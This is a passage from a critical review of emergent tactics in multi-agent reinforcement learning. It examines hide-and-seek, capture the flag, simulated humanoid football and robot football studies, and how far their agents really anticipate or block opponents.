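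The main version of the game varied the team sizes, the number of boxes and the room layout from game to game. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer phases emerged, and the hiders sometimes settled on simpler tactics, such as running away while carrying a box as a shield. A simple tactic may work well enough in an environment that hardly changes, which leaves both teams with little pressure to learn a better one.

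### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents might have learned to use boxes and ramps without an opponent, given enough encouragement to explore. To test this, Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In their main version, called count-based exploration, the program counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives larger rewards for rarely visited ones.

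The outcome depended heavily on what counted as a state. When the state included only the positions of the boxes, the agents had to move a box to reach a new state, and they moved the boxes around with no apparent purpose. When the state included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents interacted with the objects much less. This makes sense because an agent can then keep reaching new states by changing its own position and speed, without touching a box.

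OpenAI concludes that competition should scale better than curiosity as environments grow more complex. The comparison shows that competition led agents to arrange objects usefully and that the kind of curiosity tested didn't. I would put less weight on the prediction about scale, because the judgement that shelters are more meaningful than scattered boxes comes from watching the agents, and the exploring agents, unlike those playing hide-and-seek, had no goal that made shelters useful.

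### Do the agents understand objects?

Agents seem to need some knowledge of how boxes behave to build a shelter in a room with a new layout. Baker and colleagues devised five tests of whether that knowledge carried over to other tasks. They further trained the hide-and-seek networks on each test and compared them with networks pretrained with count-based exploration and networks trained from scratch.

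| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch from a fixed spot and report how many boxes went left and right | Slightly worse than after count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
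| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score, but slightly slower to learn |

OpenAI ran each comparison three times, except the blueprint test, which it ran six times because the results varied more. The advantages of pretraining on hide-and-seek were small, and OpenAI says that it did not drastically improve performance or the time needed to learn.

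The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the agents understand objects. The agents had built shelters around themselves over many millions of games, but this gave them no head start in building one around a cylinder. Their success in sequential lock is easier to explain, since seekers had practised using ramps to get into closed rooms.

OpenAI's explanation is that the skills were "entangled". The network can move boxes precisely, but that ability is tied to the circumstances of hide-and-seek, and a modest amount of further training doesn't separate them. If this is right, the agents learned something like "when the seekers are frozen and there is a gap beside me, bring a box", with no reusable component for "boxes block things". However, the tests can't establish that such a component is absent, because they measure how quickly a network learns a new task with further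 training, and a network could contain useful knowledge that this training is slow to reach.

The agents still learned to play hide-and-seek in many different arrangements. The rooms and boxes changed from game to game, so a memorised sequence of moves would have failed. But what they learned transferred only weakly to other games with the same objects. An agent that reliably blocks a doorway in hide-and-seek may therefore not block an opponent in a task with a different goal, even if the required movements are identical.

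### Does the sequence recur?

The first four phases reappeared in several later studies. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) used the same environment, network design and training settings with their own software. Their agents progressed from chasing to locking boxes, then using ramps, then locking ramps, and reached this fourth phase up to five times faster than in the original study. When Mei and colleagues doubled the size of the playground, the agents still learned to lock the ramps but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. This replication is useful but not fully independent, because Yi Wu is an author of both papers.

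Two other studies used a smaller version with a single room in one corner. In *AutoDIME*, a second program, called a teacher, chose where the boxes and ramp started, and the first four phases all appeared. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also changed where training games began and found the same order. The hiders blocked the door with the box, the seeker brought the ramp to the wall, and the hiders then locked the ramp inside the room or far from the wall. The order therefore seems robust to changes in training. None of these studies reports box surfing, so the last two phases are much less well supported than the first four.

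The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), puts one hider and one seeker in a similar environment and controls both with a pretrained foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a vast body of data. The agents see rendered images from a first-person view and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviews its attempts and writes down lessons for the next round, instead of being trained by reinforcement learning. The hiders built a shelter with panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). The corresponding tactics took about 25 million and 100 million games in the original.

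The paper rightly warns against using these numbers to compare efficiency, since a pretrained model already has general knowledge about ramps and walls. The model's training data may well also have included descriptions of OpenAI's famous experiment, in which case the agents could have been carrying out a known plan. The hiders again built shelters before the seekers used ramps, but from one recorded run it is hard to tell whether the shelters pushed the seekers to use ramps or the seekers just needed longer to learn a harder manoeuvre. The run's reported milestones end with ramp use and include no ramp defence or surfing.

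## Team games: capture the flag and simulated humanoid football

Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents new tasks and further training to find out what they had learned. Two DeepMind studies, one of capture the flag and one of simulated football, examined trained agents more directly. In both, researchers looked for facts about the game in the activity of an agent's network. In the football study, they also moved players to new positions to see how much an agent's behaviour changed.

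### Rewards that change during training

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team of two has a base with a flag. To score, a player touches the opponents' flag, carries it home and touches its own team's flag, which must be at the base. Players can also tag opponents from a distance. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and restarts at its own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

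The map varies from game to game, so an agent can't rely on a memorised route. Each agent sees a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels and doesn't receive the other players' positions.

Agents trained by self-play with only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss learned nothing because the reward was too sparse. Agents did learn when they received the game's standard points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 2 for tagging an opponent carrying one, but they levelled off below strong human players.

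Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let each agent's rewards change during training. The game registers 13 kinds of event, including picking up a flag, tagging an opponent, and a capture by the other team. Each agent has its own *internal reward* for every event. The researchers decided which events were good or bad, and training adjusted how much each one counted.

The adjustment used *population-based training*. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced this method for tuning the settings of a group of networks while they learn. In the capture-the-flag version, thirty agents play with and against one another and learn from their internal rewards. From time to time, the program compares one agent with another. If the first is weaker by a set margin, it copies the stronger agent's network, internal rewards and training settings.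 The program then changes a few of the copied numbers by 20%, up or down, and gives the agent at least 1,000 games to learn with them. Over many rounds, rewards that lead to wins spread through the population.

Agents also draw their opponents from the population, rather than from a pool of stored past versions like the one Bansal's wrestlers trained against. They are more likely to face players of similar strength. If *x* is an agent's estimated probability of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight in the draw is proportional to exp(−18(*x* − 0.5)²). An evenly matched opponent gets a weight of 1, one the agent beats two-thirds of the time gets 0.61, and one it always beats gets 0.01. This weighting favours close games, which give the agent the most to learn from because their results are the hardest to predict. AlphaStar's default weighting instead favoured the hardest opponents.

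The internal rewards include a bonus for tagging a flag carrier and a penalty when the opponents score, so they directly favour stopping the other team, and only how agents do this can be emergent. During training, the weight on picking up the flag fell, while the bonus for tagging and the penalty for conceding doubled.

### Matches against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played with and against the agents in random teams, on maps new to both. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and they won just 5% of those games.

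Part of this advantage came from speed and aim. Agents took 258 milliseconds on average to try to tag a newly visible opponent, while people took 559. Agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts and people in 48%, though people were better at long range, where they made 17% of their tags and agents made only 0.5%. To test how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of the agents' tags at random. With accuracy reduced to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of games against scripted opponents, compared with 100% at full accuracy. This suggests that good aim doesn't explain the whole result, though scripted opponents are a weaker test than people.

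The researchers also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. On a fixed, complex map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had played exploratory games, mapped the agents' preferred routes, and talked to each other during play to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

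The testers' success on the fixed map resembles that of Littman's challengers, which also faced players that had stopped learning. Nothing in the agents' training had removed their habits, so changing the map probably protected the agents by making those habits harder to work out.

### Sorting play into tactics

Jaderberg and colleagues used software to look for recurring patterns in capture the flag, whereas most of the evidence for tactics in simulated wrestling came from watching videos. They cut games into two-second pieces and described each step of play by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an opponent was visible or who held a flag. A network compressed each piece to a short list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the pieces into 32 groups. The researchers then interpreted the groups and counted how often each one occurred at different points in training.

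Three of the groups match tactics that human players use:

- In *opponent base camping*, an agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Agents discovered this early in training.
- In *teammate following*, an agent accompanies a teammate who is carrying the flag. This became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- In *home base defence*, an agent guards its own base. This became more common toward the end.

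An agent camping in the opponents' base is acting on where the flag will be, which fits the definition of anticipation. It can do this without predicting what any opponent will do, because it only needs to have learned that the flag always reappears in the same place. Camping appeared only in agents whose network had a two-speed memory, in which one part updates at every step and another only every several steps.

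Home base defence is the closest of the three tactics to blocking. It became more common as the internal penalty for conceding a capture rose, so the changing rewards may well have caused the increase. The counts don't measure how much any of the tactics helped a team win.

### Reading facts from the network

An agent that sees only part of the map needs to remember what it saw earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues checked what information its memory held with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts. For each fact, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the units' activity into a probability.

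Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points. Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation.

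Single units also came to represent some facts. One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This kind of information was spread across the network after 45,000 games but concentrated in a single unit by about 200,000. Nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts, so they learned to because it helped them collect reward.

The probes are good evidence that the agents kept track of the game, including things outside their view. They are weaker evidence of anticipation. Twenty frames is at most about 1.3 seconds, and many facts about the game stay the same for that long, so a probe can often answer a question about the near future by reading the present. One of the future questions was "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and the answer depends largely on the agent's own plans. A stricter test would look only at moments when an opponent is about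 to do something new. (Whether an agent *uses* a fact that a probe can read is a further question.)

### From copied movements to football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained teams of two simulated humanoids, each with 56 movable joints. The ball bounces back from the edge of the pitch, and there are no fouls. Unlike the capture-the-flag agents, the players receive the positions and velocities of the ball and the other players directly. Training had three stages:

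1. *Movement.* The researchers took about 1 hour 45 minutes of motion recordings from staged football scenes and cut them into 1,245 snippets. They trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet and then combined these policies in one network, the motor module. A player's policy now chooses a short-term intention, and the motor module turns it into joint movements.
2. *Drills.* Players practised four tasks alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. The researchers then trained a general version of each skill that doesn't depend on seeing the drill's target.
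3. *Two-against-two football.* Three separate populations of 16 players trained by population-based training. Each team consisted of two copies of the same policy. The players paid a penalty for behaving unlike all four drill skills, but could switch freely between them.

The football reward was +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, plus two shaping rewards. One went only to the team's closest player to the ball, for moving toward it. The other was for sending the ball toward the opponents' goal. Neither shaping reward had a term for opponents or passing.

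Good play required both the drills and the shaping rewards. Without the shaping rewards, players learned to score but couldn't get up after a fall. Without the drills, two of the three populations learned to roll along the floor instead of running, and the third learned to fall on the ball and hit it with its hands. In another comparison, the researchers added rewards for kicking toward a teammate and for spreading out over the pitch. These players did worse overall than players without the extra rewards, and they moved the ball toward the goal about 30% more slowly. The best teams therefore learned to coordinate without being rewarded for it, though their coordination depended on a great deal of preparation.

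### Moving another player

To measure how much players took account of one another, Liu and colleagues used *counterfactual policy divergence*, which *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) had introduced for football between much simpler bodies. They start with an arrangement *s* of the players and the ball, move one object *b* to a random place to get a new arrangement *s*′, and compare what the policy π would do in each:

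CPD(π, *b*) = average of KL( π(· | *s*′) ‖ π(· | *s*) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a player goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If moving an opponent changes both probabilities to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If moving the opponent only lowers the probability of going left to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01.

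After about five hours of football training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end of training, after about six weeks, moving the ball had less than 5 times as much effect as moving the teammate and about 10 times as much as moving an opponent. Liu and colleagues report that the effects of moving a teammate or an opponent increased significantly, so the ratios did not fall only because the ball came to matter less.

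These results show that players learned to respond to where opponents are, but not that they predicted where opponents would go. A defender that always ran straight at the nearest opponent would get a high score without predicting anything. The researchers also took the measurement on the first step of a game, with the network's memory in a random state, so the player had no earlier play to learn from. Changing only an opponent's velocity, and not its position, would come closer to testing anticipation, because velocity indicates where the opponent will be next. Liu and colleagues mention this variant but define the measure by position.

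### The passing test

The researchers also used a *set piece*, a controlled test that starts from a chosen arrangement of players and ball. One attacker, the passer, starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby. Its teammate, the receiver, starts near the halfway line, on the left or right wing with equal probability. Two defenders start near the centre, and play lasts five seconds.

The passer scores 1 if its first forward kick goes toward the receiver's side and 0 if it goes toward the other side. It scores 0.5 if it kicks backward or a defender reaches the ball first. A passer that ignored the receiver would average 0.5. Early in training, the average fell below this, perhaps because teammates that had not learned to cooperate were keeping out of each other's way. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.6.

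This is a modest improvement on chance, and the test only measures whether the ball went to the correct side, a much looser standard than an accurate pass. The passer can also see the receiver's position from the start, so it can do well just by responding to that position.

Liu and colleagues also analysed the critic's output, which has a separate part for the reward from scoring goals. In the same set piece, they calculated how strongly this part correlated with whether the ball was travelling toward the receiver's wing. The correlation was negative for about the first ten hours and ended between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passers and receivers.

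This comes closer to prediction, since the critic estimates future reward and the ball hasn't yet reached the teammate. But the critic predicts the chance of a goal, and it could learn from experience that a ball moving toward a teammate tends to lead to goals without representing what the teammate will do next. The result may also depend on the partner, because every player had trained alongside a copy of itself.

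### Getting into position

*Off-ball scoring opportunity*, a statistic from the analysis of human football, estimates the chance that a player without the ball will soon score. For each place on the pitch, it multiplies the probabilities that the ball will go there, that the player will control it there, and that a shot from there will score. A place near the goal is therefore worth little if an opponent would reach the ball first. To estimate who would get there first, the formula assumes that a player keeps going in a straight line for half a second and then runs directly to where the ball will arrive.

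Liu and colleagues calculated the statistic for receivers at the moment of a pass and found that it rose significantly after the first day of training, though none of the rewards directly encouraged this. Prediction is built into the statistic's formula, so a player can score well on it without predicting anything. The players may have learned that certain positions relative to the ball and the goal tend to be useful.

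Values from different points in training are also hard to compare, because the researchers refitted the formula at each point to the players' current running speed, passing speed and scoring record. Better finishing could therefore raise the statistic even if receivers stood in the same places as before.

### Movement before awareness

The football players' skills developed in a consistent order. After six hours of training, players could get up from 80% of falls. Their running speed and possession of the ball also improved rapidly during the first day, but cooperation got worse because both teammates chased the ball. Players began to divide the work and respond more to one another only after that.

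| Measurement | Early in football training | After about six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of moving the ball, relative to the teammate | 40 times (at five hours) | Less than 5 times |
| Effect of moving the ball, relative to either opponent | 700 times (at five hours) | About 10 times |
| Score in the passing test | Below 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between the critic's estimate and a ball moving toward the receiver | Negative (first ten hours) | 0.2 to 0.4 |
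| Division of labour | Falling during the first day | Above 0.85 |
| Share of passes longer than 10 metres | Below 20% (at one day) | About 40% |

*Division of labour* is the time that only one teammate is within two metres of the ball, as a proportion of the time that at least one is. If at least one is that close 60% of the time and both are 9% of the time, the result is (0.60 − 0.09)/0.60 = 0.85. The reward probably encouraged division of labour, because the teammate further from the ball earned nothing for running toward it. But the same reward was in place while division of labour was falling, so it can't be the whole explanation.

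The training stages also imposed some of this order. The first two stages taught movement and ball skills with no other player present, so players could only learn about others in the third. The order continued within the third stage, which is more informative because opponents were present from the start. A likely reason is that a player that can't yet stay upright or control the ball gains little from knowing where an opponent stands.

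Liu and colleagues collected most of these statistics in matches against 13 evaluation players that the populations never trained against. After about two weeks, the best agent beat all of them decisively, so its skills worked against some unfamiliar opponents. However, these players varied widely in ability, and the weakest moved at random.

Interceptions are the statistic closest to blocking. The number a team made minus the number it conceded was still rising well after the first day of training. This could be because the players got better at judging the ball's path or because they ran faster.

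### Information about the future

Like Jaderberg and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used probes to read facts from the players' networks, and they compared the results with probes on the raw observations. They scored the probes by averaging the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing again gives 50%. The probes detected whether an opponent was the closest player to the ball more accurately from the network (80%) than from the observations (62%), but they were less accurate from the network at detecting whether an opponent had fallen over (68% compared with 85%). Training had apparently made the more useful facts about opponents easier to read and the less useful ones harder to read.

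The researchers then trained probes to predict facts about the future from each player's network, and compared the probes' accuracy with the player's rating from match results. Among five players from the best population, the probes were more accurate for the stronger players. The same was true across the four training schemes.

This is the most direct evidence of prediction in either study, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers averaged over many facts, including some about the player itself and the ball, so the result needn't reflect better prediction of opponents. Stronger players may also produce more orderly games, with fewer falls and scrambles, which are easier for any observer to predict.

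Prediction is easier to distinguish from tracking when a ball bounces off a wall, because a defender that follows the ball's current position will go the wrong way. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes a four-legged robot defender that moved early to intercept such a rebound, but only as an illustrative case.

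## One-on-one football between small humanoid robots

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in simulation to play one-on-one football, then ran it without further training on physical humanoid robots 51 cm tall. Their paper, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *Science Robotics* in April 2024 and reports that the agent learned "to anticipate ball movements and to block opponent shots". The evidence for blocking is fairly good, although the controlled test took place in simulation. The evidence for anticipation is thinner and mostly concerns the ball.

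### What the policy observes

The robot is a Robotis OP3, which weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 powered joints. It plays on a pitch 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with goals 0.8 metres across and ramps around the edge that return the ball. The policy sets a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. It gets the positions of the ball and both robots from a motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the pitch to track reflective markers on them.

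The policy receives the five most recent readings of the robot's own joints, balance and velocity, but only the current position and velocity of the ball and the opponent. It also receives the positions of the two goals. The network has no memory, so it cannot use earlier readings of the ball and opponent. It does not receive the opponent's joint angles or the direction the opponent is facing, so it cannot detect a leg swinging back before a kick. Bansal's simulated goalkeeper did receive the kicker's joint angles.

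### Two skills combined in one player

In the first stage, the researchers trained two separate policies. The *soccer skill* learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Each game ended if the learner fell, so this policy never had to get up. The *get-up skill* learned to move between body poses taken from the robot's ready-made routine for standing up.

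In the second stage, they *distilled* the two skills into a single policy, which means that they trained a new network partly to imitate the old ones. It imitates the soccer skill when the robot is upright and the get-up skill when it isn't. In each case, training maximises

(1 − λ) × (the critic's estimate of future reward) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_skill)

where π is the new policy and the KL divergence measures how far it departs from the skill. While the estimated reward is below a set threshold, λ rises toward 1 and the policy mostly imitates. Above the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the policy learns from reward alone. The agent can therefore move beyond both skills once it plays well enough.

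The second stage also introduced self-play, with opponents drawn from an untrained agent and the earliest quarter of the learner's saved versions. Haarnoja and colleagues found that drawing from all the versions made training less stable and led to worse play. Bansal's humanoid wrestlers, in contrast, did best when trained against the newest half of their past opponents. The results probably differ because early versions of the OP3 agent had the two skills to imitate and soon offered some resistance, whereas early wrestlers offered very little.

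During training, the critic received a number identifying the current opponent, because the expected reward depends on the opponent. The policy didn't receive this number, so it had to apply the same rule to every opponent.

### A reward with no term for blocking

The table lists the reward terms and their weights for the soccer skill and the full game. All terms except the rewards for goals apply at every step.

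| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Soccer skill | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Reward for a goal | 1000 | 1000 |
| Conceding | Penalty when the opponent scores | 0 | 1000 |
| Speed | Reward for moving forward | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Approaching the ball | Reward for speed toward the ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interference | Penalty for heading toward the opponent from within 1 metre | 1 | 1 |
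| Being out of play | Penalty while on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | None | 0.5 |
| Staying upright | Reward for a small tilt angle | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Knee load | Penalty for high forces on the knees | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The small reward terms add up over many steps, but goals still outweigh them. A robot that runs at the ball at 0.5 metres per second and stays upright earns 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.095 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.095/(1 − 0.99) = 9.5. A goal ten seconds (400 steps) away is worth 1000 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 18.

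None of these terms rewards standing between the ball and the goal. Blocking increases an agent's reward only by making conceding less likely. Two of the terms slightly discourage it, because the reward for approaching the ball favours the most direct route and the interference penalty deters agents from closing in on an opponent.

The agent almost certainly learned to block in the second stage, because the soccer skill was trained with no penalty for conceding and against an opponent that stayed on the floor. Blocking meets the middle standard for "without explicit design", which requires that no reward term describe the tactic. It doesn't meet the strictest standard, because the agent needed shaping rewards and two pretrained skills to learn it.

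Other robot football projects have rewarded defending more directly. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, the agents lost 1000 points for conceding a goal and 5 whenever an opponent was close to the ball. They made five decisions per second, so if the smaller penalty applies at each decision, they would lose as many points when an opponent stayed close to the ball for 40 seconds as when they conceded a goal.

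### Blocking a shot that never comes

Haarnoja and colleagues used several set pieces with a stationary opponent to test whether the OP3 agent took account of its opponent. The interception test, which they ran in simulation, bears most directly on blocking. The opponent started with the ball, and each trial lasted eight seconds. In all 10 trials, the agent first moved onto the line between the ball and its own goal, then went for the ball. In 10 control trials, the opponent started away from the ball, and the agent went straight to the ball.

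Some teams in RoboCup, the international robot football competition, program this defence by hand. The OP3 agent learned it in training, and comparison with the control trials shows that it depended on the opponent's position.

The control is imperfect because moving the opponent away from the ball removes both the danger of a shot and the interference penalty for approaching the ball. The penalty might explain why the agent didn't go straight to the ball when the opponent was there, but it doesn't explain well why the agent went to the line between the ball and the goal.

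In the obstacle test, which used real robots, the opponent stood halfway between the agent and the ball, 1.5 metres from each. The agent walked around it in all 10 trials and scored in 9. When the opponent stood to one side, the agent took the direct route and scored in 13 of 14 trials, so the detour reduced its scoring rate only slightly, if at all. The interference penalty directly encourages keeping clear of an opponent, which makes the detour less surprising than the defending.

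In a third test, the agent took about 30 short steps on average when it approached an opponent in possession, and about 20 longer strides when the opponent was away from the ball. Human defenders also shorten their steps so that they can change direction quickly. The researchers say the reason for the robot's short steps is unclear, and suggest that it may simply have been taking care to stay on the line between ball and goal. A longer route would also raise the number of steps, so the count alone is weak evidence that the agent was preparing to react.

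Each of these tests had only 10 to 14 trials per condition, enough to establish a strong tendency but not a precise rate.

### What the critic learned about position

The researchers also examined the critic by constructing artificial game situations, changing one thing at a time, and mapping the predicted reward.

One map of the critic's values varies the velocity of a ball just in front of the agent. The values are high when the ball is travelling toward the opponent's goal or staying within the agent's reach. A second map varies the opponent's position. The value is much lower when the opponent stands between the ball and the goal the agent is attacking, so the critic had also learned that being blocked is a disadvantage.

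Two further maps show how value changes with the agent's own position. When the opponent is far from the ball, value is highest where the agent can shoot. When the opponent is close to the ball, ridges of high value appear where the agent would block a shot. The slope of the map favours a curved path to these ridges, much like the one the agent took in the interception test.

These maps help explain how a reward for goals could produce the detour, since training reinforces steps toward positions to which the critic assigns high values. However, the maps cover only a few hand-picked situations, and the critic is not used after training. The maps therefore show what training encouraged, which isn't necessarily what the policy does in every game.

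### How far "anticipate" applies

The claim that agents learn to anticipate is most plausible for the ball. A policy that receives the ball's position and velocity has enough information to act on where the ball will be. If the ball is rolling sideways at 0.5 metres per second and the robot needs two seconds to reach it, the robot should aim for a point one metre further along. Haarnoja and colleagues report that soccer agents became better at anticipating the ball with longer training, for example when kicking a moving ball, but give no measurement of this. For an early version that used a camera, they show a single run in which the robot adjusts its steps to meet a rolling ball.

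Predicting an opponent is much harder from the information this policy receives. The opponent's position and velocity indicate where it is likely to be a moment later, and its position relative to the ball suggests where it might shoot. But the policy receives no information about whether the opponent is turning its body or starting a kick. Since it has no memory, it also can't learn during a match that an opponent always shoots left. The researchers acknowledge that a full history of observations could help the agent adapt to its opponent in subtler ways.

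The interception test doesn't show whether the agent predicts what its opponent will do, because the agent could pass by standing between the ball and the goal whenever the opponent has the ball. This rule is useful against most opponents and takes account of where the ball could go next, but it doesn't require the agent to predict when, where or even whether this particular opponent will shoot. The opponent in the test was never going to shoot, and the agent still covered the line to the goal every time. The hide-and-seek agents could likewise have learned to lock ramps without predicting what their opponents would do.

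DeepMind published videos of five matches between real robots and describes them as typical. The study's pictures include a blocked shot, but the researchers didn't report how many shots the robots blocked in these matches, or whether the defender moved before or after the ball did.

### Removing parts of the training

The result depended heavily on the design of the training. When the researchers removed the pretrained skills and based the reward only on goals scored and conceded, the agents never learned to stand. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. When the researchers removed only the pretrained skills and kept the shaping rewards, the agents learned to get up and then stood still. The penalty for being on the ground had ruled out rolling, but the agents still couldn't learn both to walk and to score.

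Removing the small reward for moving forward prevented the soccer skill from being learned at all. Removing the reward for approaching the ball slowed the skill's training but slightly improved its final performance, while the full agent ended up slightly worse.

The comparison of opponents had a less expected result. Agents trained only in self-play did slightly better against six fixed opponents than agents that had trained directly against those six. The researchers chose opponents trained in various ways, and had each agent play 100 matches against each of them at regular points in training. The results are averaged over five training runs.

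This suggests that tactics learned in self-play can work against opponents outside the pool. But the six opponents included an agent produced by the full training method, so at least one probably resembled those the self-play agents had trained against.

### From simulation to the pitch

The agent could still play when transferred to a real robot, but it scored less often. In a test that gave the robot ten seconds to get up from the ground and score, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. It got up and kicked the ball every time. It also walked 181% faster and took 63% less time to get up than the robot's scripted controller.

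To prepare the agent for real robots, the researchers varied the floor friction, added random weights and delays, and pushed the simulated robot during training. Agents trained without these disturbances fell every step or two on the real robots and couldn't score. Similar tests of blocking on the real pitch would have been useful, because a defender that arrives half a second late may fail to block its opponent.

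Haarnoja and colleagues list several other limits. They had to design the reward and choose the get-up poses by hand, and they tuned the reward weights through an extensive search. Self-play was sometimes unstable. Motion capture often lost track of the ball near the corners. The robots' joints loosened with use, and their behaviour depended so much on battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. In early trials with two players per team, agents learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate but were less agile.

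### Playing from a camera

*Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for motion capture. The policy receives 40-by-30-pixel images from a camera in the robot's head and readings from its body. The reward and the two training stages stayed the same, and opponents again came from the first quarter of saved versions of the policy. The critic still received the true positions during training.

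The important change for anticipation is that the network has a memory, because a robot that can look in only one direction at a time needs to remember where the ball went. Tirumala and colleagues trained probes to estimate positions from the network's activity, and these located the ball accurately even after the robot had kicked it out of view. The network was therefore tracking the ball without observing it, which is a fairly literal form of prediction. The probes were less accurate for the opponent, and the results are presented as example maps without average errors.

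The agents also learned to look for the ball, although the reward function had no term for this. In one simulated test, the researchers let the robot move only its head while a ball rolled past at up to 1 metre per second. Over 16 runs, the robot moved its camera to keep the ball in view.

The evidence for blocking is weaker than in the earlier study because it consists of illustrated examples, with no equivalent of the interception test. In penalty tests against a stationary opponent, the camera-based agent scored 86% of the time in simulation, compared with 82% for the agent that received exact positions. On real robots, the figures were 40% and 58%. The standard error of that 18-point gap is about 13 points, so it is uncertain how much using a camera reduces scoring.

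### Later football robots

Much of the more recent work concentrates on ball handling. In *SkillX* (2026), one policy performs several football skills on a humanoid. Its inputs are the positions of the ball and a target, the state of the robot's body, its previous action and a command that selects the skill. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) also trains one policy to move, dribble, trap and kick on command. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports a 99.66% success rate in simulation for shooting a stationary ball at a goal two metres wide. These are useful advances in movement, but a policy that receives no information about an opponent, like the one in *SkillX*, can't learn to anticipate or block one.

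Team matches have also grown larger. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes a RoboCup team that won all its Middle Division matches, with three and five robots per side, and played in what the team calls the first humanoid matches with eleven per side. Match results measure a whole system, so they can't show whether any part of it predicts what opponents will do.

The four-legged robots in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* show blocking more clearly, this time by an attacker. In simulated games of two against one, one attacker learned to stand in the defender's way while its teammate moved behind them and passed the ball forward. The reward had no term for this screening, but the designers had added a rule that stops a robot from walking toward another when a collision is predicted. The rule probably makes screening more effective because the defender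 can't push through, much as the collision rule made blocking useful in Littman's grid soccer.

### A goalkeeper that has to predict

A penalty kick tests anticipation better than a stationary opponent does because the attacker has a choice to make. In *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid kicker against a four-legged goalkeeper. The kicker aims at either the left or the right region. The goalkeeper gets +5 for a stop, −5 for a goal, and no reward for predicting correctly. Both robots have fixed movement skills, and self-play trains only the policies that direct those skills.

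The researchers built prediction into the goalkeeper instead of leaving it to emerge. A separate network, called an estimator, predicts the side of the shot from what the goalkeeper has observed so far. The goalkeeper's policy learned how to respond to these predictions.

Geng and colleagues found that the final side of the shot could be predicted with about 92% accuracy half a second before the kicker touched the ball. The kicker could still change sides until about 0.29 seconds before contact, so for roughly a fifth of a second the shot was predictable but could still change, and a goalkeeper that moved early risked being fooled. In one trial on real robots, a late change of direction sent the goalkeeper the wrong way. In another, the goalkeeper predicted the final side despite a late change and made the save.

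The researchers compared four goalkeepers in simulation against the same kicker, over about 1,000 shots each.

| Goalkeeper | Correct predictions | Saves |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the original estimator's prediction | 36.7% | 24.0% |
| Can also wait | 73.2% | 24.6% |
| Can wait and use a decoy | 45.6% | 42.2% |
| Acts on a replacement estimator's prediction | 72.2% | 47.2% |

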